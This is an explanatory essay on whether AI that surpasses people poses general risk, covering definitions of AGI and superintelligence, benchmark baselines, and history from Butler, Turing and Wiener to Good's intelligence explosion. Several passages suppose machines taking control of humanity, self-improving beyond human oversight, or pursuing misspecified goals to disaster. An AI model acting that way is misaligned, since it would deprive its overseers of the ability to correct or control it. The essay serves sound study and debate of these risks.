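# Does AI that outperforms people in some domains pose a general risk? The debate and its history

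## What it means to call a machine smarter than a person

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Machines have overtaken people at one such task after another, and since the nineteenth century people have argued over whether that makes the machines a danger to everyone. Much of the argument depends on what "smarter than a person" means, because a machine can be far smarter than a person by one definition and not smarter at all by another.

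Pocket calculators have beaten everybody alive at arithmetic for decades, and nobody is frightened of them. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof did alarm people. The same month, Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. But in September, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, had said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of people.

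Getting from a calculator to that kind of alarm takes two inferences. The first is that a machine that beats people at a task is more capable in general, and the second is that a more capable machine is dangerous. People often make both at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, responding to the Riemann proof by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The same article raises a doubt about the first inference. The skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding (a domain is a field of tasks that call on related skills), so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The first inference depends on what researchers call transfer,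 the carrying over of skill from one domain to another.

The second inference needs its own evidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory Google DeepMind, distinguishes what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it will tend to do, such as how willing it is to take risks or how far its behaviour fits human values. A very capable system with mild propensities might do little harm. A system might also be dangerous without being generally capable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, points out that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and that this could be a dangerous combination.

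A general risk is a danger to society at large or to humanity, as opposed to a fault that harms the users of one product. A tutoring program that teaches the wrong dates fails its pupils, and a better program would fix the problem. An AI system that enabled a criminal group to shut down hospitals across a country would be a general risk. The term "systemic risk" has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses it only for risks that come from the widespread use of highly capable AI across the economy, such as disruption to labour markets. The EU's AI Act applies it to risks of large-scale harm. General risk covers both meanings, whether the harm is slow or sudden.

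### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI works in one domain or a few, so a chess engine is narrow however well it plays. General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers still disagree about how to measure it, despite proposals for a single mathematical scale, such as the Legg–Hutter measure.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions of it have always differed. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can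 do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves out physical work and the comparison with the brain. OpenAI, in its charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is much more demanding than Legg's, since the machine has to beat people and work without close supervision, but it ignores abilities with no clear market price.

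Money has depended on the choice of definition. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, a panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article does not explain how the panel would decide.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with others and making wise decisions. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual could, they are not intellects and they do much worse than a single brain in some fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific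 community. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine could outperform people in many fields and still not be superintelligent if it fell short in more than a few others.

Later definitions still cover a broad range of tasks but change whom the machine must outperform. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, compares the machine with "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares require that even organised groups of people could not compete with it in any practically important domain. They use a weaker term, "smarter-than-human", for a machine that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, although people still do better at a few tasks, and they argue that even such a machine could cause human extinction. What it means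 to say that superintelligence is near therefore depends on whom the speaker is comparing the machine with, because the gap between one brilliant person and a well-run institution is large.

### Better than which people?

Most claims that a machine has surpassed people rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A comparison with people requires a human baseline, the score that some group of people achieves on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, then calculating the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms. The test questions should stay private, because a model whose training data included the answers will score well whether or not it has the ability being tested.

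Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows that whether a machine outperforms people can depend on how the human score is calculated. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, brought together about forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates to attempt 23 questions from FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics questions. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access but without generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now long out of date, solved 22% of the questions. That was more than the average team, which solved 19%, but less than the 35% that at least one of the eight teams solved.

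Neither count is quite fair. No team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, while pooling the teams gives people eight attempts at each question and the model only one. People might also have scored a good deal higher with more time, whereas the model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI tried to adjust the human scores to the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, and arrived at 30% by the average and 52% by the pooled count. But the adjustment was evidently unreliable, because Epoch AI found that it would give o4-mini about 37%, when the model actually scored 19% on the full benchmark.

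Whether a machine counts as smarter than a person can depend on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would include only people who are literate and fluent in English. A chess program weaker than most club players would still beat most adults, because most adults hardly play. It would rank high in the representative sample but low among skilled chess players. The best person alive is a tougher standard still, and an ordinary sample will usually miss them. Burnell and colleagues caution that a machine at the 99th percentile of their sample does not necessarily match the full range of human ability.

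Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI system with whatever search engine or other software is built in, because that is how people will use it. They concede that, oddly, a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. Morris and colleagues reach a similar view from the example of self-driving cars, which they compare with a driver who has modern safety aids because the car would replace that driver.

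Some researchers have given up on a single human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, reports none because the human pass rate would vary with people's experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, instead asks developers to disclose how they chose their human baseline, including the experts' fields and the resources they could use. Disclosure seems more useful because it at least lets readers see which people the AI outperformed.

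Even when an AI system fairly beats people on a benchmark, the result only shows how well it does on that benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, where they face unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems that the tests leave out.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and colleagues tried to organize these comparisons by separating how well a system performs from how widely. Their grid has six rows for performance and two columns for scope. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's examples date from 2023.

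| Level | Cut-off | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowd-work services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | no system |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | no system |
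| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | no system |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | no system (this cell is superintelligence) |

The calculator is in the bottom row because Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI. On performance alone it would be in the top row, though still in the narrow column. Its placement is slightly at odds with the scheme's first principle, which is to judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at level 4, and the later chess engine Stockfish is at level 5. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is also at level 5 because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists.

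ChatGPT, by contrast, appears in the general column but only at level 1, because a general system must reach a level's cut-off on most tasks to earn that level. The chatbots of September 2023 matched a median skilled adult at short essays and simple code but fell short at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. That rating is now out of date. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed mathematics and science problems that require novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, and the Riemann proof came nine months later.

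The grid can obscure risks because it rates a general system by its performance on most tasks. A system that was superhuman at computer security and middling at everything else would rate as "Competent AGI", so the label would be of little use to someone worried about cyberattacks. The grid also classes systems only as "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relates an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that this choice hides the difference between a system that has mastered three domains and one that has mastered thirty. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps instead. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

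### How developers make a frontier model and turn it into an agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a program of many simple connected units in which a number, the weight, sets the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much recent progress has come from using tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Models also learn to write out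 intermediate steps before they answer. Progress has been especially marked in formal domains, where such checks are possible, which helps to explain why the models' abilities are "jagged", excellent at some difficult tasks and poor at some basic ones.

A model takes an input and returns an output. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, carries out the action the model selects, returns the result and asks for the next action. It usually also stores notes to help the model keep track of the task. The same model can answer a question about travel in one product and book the flights in another, without any change to its weights.

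The difference matters for the second inference. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a person doing everything to an AI acting entirely on its own. More capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to grant. A chess engine that no human can beat may be used only as a training partner. The risks they list for systems used as mere tools are modest, such as the loss of human skills. For fully autonomous agents, they list concentration of power and misalignment, which is the pursuit of goals other than those people intended.

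*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that AI is most powerful and most risky when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Calculators have no autonomy and almost no breadth, so their long record of harmlessness is weak evidence that a machine with plenty of both would be safe. It is less clear whether danger requires all three properties. An agent that breaks into computers needs autonomy and great skill in that one domain, but it presumably doesn't need to be good at unrelated tasks.

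## Early warnings that machines would overtake people, 1863 to 1965

### Samuel Butler's evolving machines

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote the letter. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery.

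Butler wrote that machines had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, in far less time than animals and plants had taken to change. People kept and improved the machines that served them, so usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals. Machines could also progress by getting smaller, as when the watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler expected people to keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for machines what intellect had done for the human race.

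In the letter, people come to serve the machines without ever being attacked by them. They feed, repair and build machines because they benefit from doing so, and every year more people spend their lives at this work. Humanity ends up like domestic horses and dogs, kindly treated and probably better off than in its "present wild state". Butler thought the machines would have good reason to be kind, since they could not reproduce without human help. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that human servitude had already begun.

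The letter is at least half a joke, and nobody could refute its ending. The comparison with evolution is also weak, since people have bred cattle for usefulness for thousands of years without being ruled by them. Butler's point about dependence is better, and it doesn't require machines to be intelligent. A country can find it impossible to give up steam engines or electricity.

Butler developed these ideas in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines. The machines' future rule is harsher in the novel than in his letter to The Press. They will govern with a rod of iron, though they still will not eat anyone. The case for destroying them is also more practical. People can keep machines and gradually be superseded by their own creations, or give them up and suffer a good deal now, which gives each generation an obvious motive to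 delay.

### Turing and Ashby on outdoing the designer

Around 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. Butler had guessed at a distant future from steam engines and watches, whereas Turing was talking about computers and had programmed some of the earliest ones.

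Turing expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He also thought that machines would soon outstrip people once they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so presumably a lesson that one machine learned need never be lost. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon* on this point. He did not explain how superior thinking would give the machines control or why they would use it. He did not think any of this was close. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article about such warnings, quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as saying that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

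Turing had assumed that a machine could do better than its designer, which many of his listeners would have denied. The usual objection was that a machine can do only what its designer makes it do. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who also built machines, took up this objection in a philosophy journal. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) concluded that it can.

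*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter reprinting some of Ashby's papers with an editor's introduction, connects his answer with the argument from design, an old argument for the existence of God. That argument holds that a made thing cannot contain more design than its maker put into it. Ashby replied that this fails for a machine that can use information from its experience, because its surroundings also contribute to its design. For example, a chess machine's design comes partly from its builder and partly from the games it plays.

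Ashby explained the mechanism more fully in a 1956 paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, reprinted in the same chapter. He began by treating intelligence as selection. A chess player selects one move from all the legal ones, and a pupil selects one answer from all the possible answers. Even a noisy vacuum tube can produce possibilities, but picking the right one is hard. The designer only has to choose a device that will pick it, just as a gardener can choose a sieve of the right mesh instead of sorting stones from soil by hand.

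Ashby then showed that the device can do more selecting than its designer did. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green. Choosing between two options is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man's one bit of selection has led to about 15.6 bits of selection by the secretary.

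Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat, made of four interconnected boxes with a needle on each. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine tried new internal settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until all four needles were steady. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would succeed.

Ashby had met the objection, at least in principle, for any task with a clear test of success. But the designer still has to supply the test, and Ashby seems to have thought this was usually the easy part. He imagined a machine that would search for a way of organising society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. It would accept any arrangement that met those conditions, including one that people would detest for a reason nobody had listed.

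### How Samuel's checkers program came to beat Samuel

The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a working program that learned to play checkers, which he had developed in his spare time over some years. He described how it worked in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

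No computer could play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, and that a machine considering three every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three and never more than twenty. It looked further when a capture was pending, because a position halfway through an exchange of pieces is a misleading guide to who is winning.

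At the end of each line of play, the program gave the position a score. It measured several features of the board, multiplied each by a weight that represented its importance, and added up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature and each w is its weight. The most important feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Other features measured the quality of the position.

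The program scored each move on the assumption that the opponent would make the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose that move A can lead to positions worth +20 or −7, depending on the reply, and move B to positions worth +4 or +3. A is then worth −7 and B is worth +3, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the position with the highest score. This procedure is called minimax. The program repeated it backwards from the furthest positions to score every move open to it.

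Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler one, the program stored positions from its games along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If it later reached a stored position at the end of a three-move search, that position's score already took account of three further moves, so the program in effect saw six moves ahead. By storing the new result, it could look even further ahead in later games.

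The other kind of learning changed the weights. Looking ahead usually gives a better estimate of a position than scoring it directly, so the program could check its formula against its own search. When the search gave a position a higher score than the formula had, the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. Samuel had two copies play each other, only one of which adjusted its weights during the game. When the adjusting copy won, the other copy took on its weights. When the adjusting copy lost repeatedly, the program changed that copy's weights drastically so that it wouldn't stay stuck.

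Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the features' correct weights. He chose not to add standard openings or other human knowledge of good play. In 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program could learn to play better than he could.

Samuel's checkers program could beat him, but that was a modest standard. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later recalled in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964) that the machine systematically defeated its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers". The program's skill also did not carry over to anything else. Samuel distinguished his method from what he called the neural-net approach, in which rewards and punishments would train a randomly connected network. He thought that neural nets should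 lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that engineers could then build were tiny compared with those of animals. His own method worked at once but required reprogramming for every new application.

Samuel also reported that the program could learn how much most features mattered, but he had to tell it that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would get better at it with practice. This bears on whether a skilled machine is dangerous, because learning improved the program's play towards whichever goal Samuel had set but did not correct the goal.

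### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Samuel's program as evidence of danger. He explained why in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960. Factories were adopting computers quickly at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

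Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so to dismiss Butler's warnings. Wiener answered that the maker of the checkers program no longer had completely effective control over it. Its opponents found its tactics original, and even how it weighted strategy could be unforeseen.

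Wiener's central argument applies even to machines that are no more intelligent than people, because machines can outdo people at a limited range of operations by being much faster and more precise. People may in principle be able to understand everything such a machine does, but understanding takes time, and the machine may finish before their criticism can be of use. Wiener compared this with a driver who sees a wall and brakes, but hits it before the brakes take effect. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

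Wiener's war-game example adds a second problem to that of speed, which is that the machine may have the wrong goal. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would need experience to learn from, but giving it enough experience of real nuclear war would wipe out humanity. Its makers would therefore have to train it on war games, with rules for what counted as winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything else, including national survival. Wiener wrote that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

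Samuel replied in *Science* that September, defending the belief that Wiener had attacked. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by the programmer's rules. He said that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

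### Which of their claims have held up

Samuel's reply that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" was already false in 1959 if read as a statement about ability, and his own checkers program is the best evidence against it. He gave the program a method of learning, and after some hours of play it was better at the game than he was, much as Ashby's reasoning would suggest.

Samuel's objection was much more accurate as a statement about goals. The program played to win at checkers because Samuel had fixed the sign of one term, and it had no way to change that goal. The objection does count against one part of Wiener's article, which compares intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a duller Roman master. The comparison doesn't fit Samuel's program because the slave has purposes of his own, and the program had only those Samuel gave it.

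But the disaster in Wiener's war game doesn't require a machine with purposes of its own. The machine does exactly what its programmers specified, and disaster follows because they specified the wrong thing. Give-away checkers is a harmless example of the same mistake. Even if Samuel was right that a machine has no will and returns only what people put into it, the country would still be destroyed.

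Samuel's account of intentions has also become harder to apply. It fits a program whose rules a person wrote and could read. Today's frontier models are closer to the neural-net approach that Samuel set aside, and nobody writes the rules they follow. People still choose the training tasks and what to reward, but any goals a model acquires may not be ones they intended or can derive from their instructions.

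Wiener's distinction between outdoing people at a task and being more intelligent than them has lasted very well, as chess engines show. His friends' forecast that machines would play master chess within 10 to 25 years also did well. A note in the Fermat's Library edition of Wiener's article puts the actual interval at roughly 23 years. His argument that a machine's speed can make human criticism useless is sound, but it applies only when people give the machine enough autonomy to act without waiting for them. Samuel's program took about 30 seconds over a move and then waited for its opponent, so anyone could have stopped it.

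Wiener agreed that the decision lay with people. In his U.S. News & World Report interview, published a few weeks before he died, he said that machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever", and that computers would declare war only if people set things up so that they could. He feared laziness and what he called the worship of gadgetry. He said people needed systems that showed what would happen if they pushed the button in various circumstances, and above all when not to push it. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, about halting computer technology. Fano thought it would be like trying to stop a river, though one could build dams. He compared a computer to a knife, dangerous only in irresponsible hands. The knife comparison leaves out Wiener's case, in which responsible people give a machine the wrong instructions and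 find out too late.

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on a 1952 article by Wiener. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised the article as level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. He judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done a great deal of good.

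Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Wiener had doubted that machines would soon translate languages or do the work of clerks and librarians without human help. Samuel thought this was wrong. Information processing had become the computer's main use, and he expected it to enter many of the domains that Wiener had ruled out. In a draft he sent to Masani in March 1981, Samuel admitted that recent progress would have greatly increased Wiener's worry. Samuel accepted that computers would match people in one domain after another, but he denied that this made them a threat. He still thought their only dangers were those of human stupidity.

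His description of a calm Wiener who later became obsessed is doubtful. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, describes an article that Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never published. In it he already warned that machines would do what people asked, which might differ from what they ought to have asked, and that people could be humble and live well with machines or be arrogant and die.

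Pessimists Archive counts Wiener, like Butler, among the prophets whose predictions failed. That judgment seems hasty. Wiener described what would happen if people gave a fast machine the wrong goal and the power to act on it. No country has let a learning machine control the launch of its nuclear weapons, so the decades without such a disaster are weak evidence about what would happen if one did. They do suggest that people can decline to take the risk, which counts against the view that the outcome is inevitable. Butler held that view, but he gave no date for the outcome.

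### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a machine better than people at every kind of thinking, whereas Wiener's dangerous machine was good at one thing. Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the key passage. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, came out in 1965.

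Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition is close to the one that Bostrom later gave for superintelligence, and a little stricter, because it allows no exceptions among intellectual activities. Good's argument from it is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
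2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. If the original machine was the best that people could design, the machines it designs should be better than it is, and they should be able to design better machines in turn. The fourth step also assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible quickly enough for the process to run away, which is still disputed. Turing had expected machines to improve through long life and conversation. Good described a faster route, because a machine that designs machines can replace the learner itself.

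Good's argument depends on only one of the abilities in his definition, the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed people at this but was mediocre at poetry and politics could apparently begin the process too. Good did not pursue this possibility. He started from a machine that was superior at everything, so in this passage he did not explain how skill in one domain might grow into skill in the others. In lines reproduced on the quotations site organism.earth, he wrote that the machines of his time were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people were more imaginative.

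Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, including those on organism.earth and in Gizmodo's article on superintelligent machines, which makes the passage read as a simple promise or a simple threat. The condition makes Good's conclusion depend on the machine's character, though he had described only its abilities. It is also circular, since people would need the machine's cooperation to find out how to secure that cooperation.

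Wiener had already given a reason to doubt that they would get it. He wrote in the *Science* article that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Good remarked only that he found it curious how seldom his own point was made outside science fiction. He still favored building such a machine, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

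## The founders' goal of general intelligence and the narrow machines that followed

Good's ultraintelligent machine was an extreme version of what AI researchers already wanted to build. Ten years earlier, four of them had proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

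The proposal lists seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. None is a game or other single task. McCarthy and colleagues wrote only that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some schemes for doing this deserved study. They did not mention danger. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, although the computers of the time might also be too slow and have too little memory.

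If people can describe each feature of intelligence separately, as the founders conjectured, researchers can also work on each one separately and hope to combine them later. The proposal does not explain how the features would combine.

### Simon and Newell's predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years and also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

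In the extracts that Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints, Simon and Newell first distinguish two kinds of problem. A well-structured problem, such as scheduling factory production, has a numerical goal and a known method of solution. An ill-structured problem lacks one or both. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to choose words rather than numbers, and has no formula for finding the best ones. Computers had so far dealt with well-structured problems, but Simon and Newell believed that heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising options without trying them all, would let computers solve ill-structured ones too. They could point to a program of their own that proved theorems in logic, another that designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Simon warned his audience that such examples were still very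 few.

A fifth forecast, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, is usually dated to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) compares the older predictions with what computers had done by the year of Kasparov's defeat. The table updates that comparison.

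| Prediction | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, though not in a title match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s; AI systems proved much more famous results in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed date; in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
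| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Not true of most theories, although computer models are common |
| Machines will be able to do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Still not true, especially of physical work |

Simon never gave up the predictions. With three years to go, he told Fortune magazine that he stood by them (Burck, *Will the computer outwit man?*, 1964). In 1998, when a philosopher emailed him to ask for a reference, he called them a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). That assessment is generous, since the chess prediction came true thirty years late. More seriously, the four predictions were meant as signs of machines' growing range, but the programs that fulfilled the chess and theorem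 predictions could do very little else.

The fifth forecast looks better in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser also doubts the period's most notorious forecast. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky the prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought that adult human-level intelligence would take more than fifty years, so the field was less united in its optimism than its famous quotations suggest.

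### Why researchers chose chess, and the first-step fallacy

Chess was practical for research because its rules are exact and anyone can see who won. But many of the first AI researchers had a more ambitious reason for studying it: they believed that a few great principles governed all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. A history that Muehlhauser quotes adds that somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

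Arthur Samuel's checkers program consistently beat him by then, but he told Burck that this did not make it superior to people in general. He said the program won through its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. A champion chess program, if anyone ever wrote one, would not be superior in general either, he said.

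The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) made a broader objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that most of it had stagnated after early success. Newell and Simon's chess program, for example, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Their logic program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous textbook, but another program proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics, which gave little support to the idea that heuristics were the key to thought.

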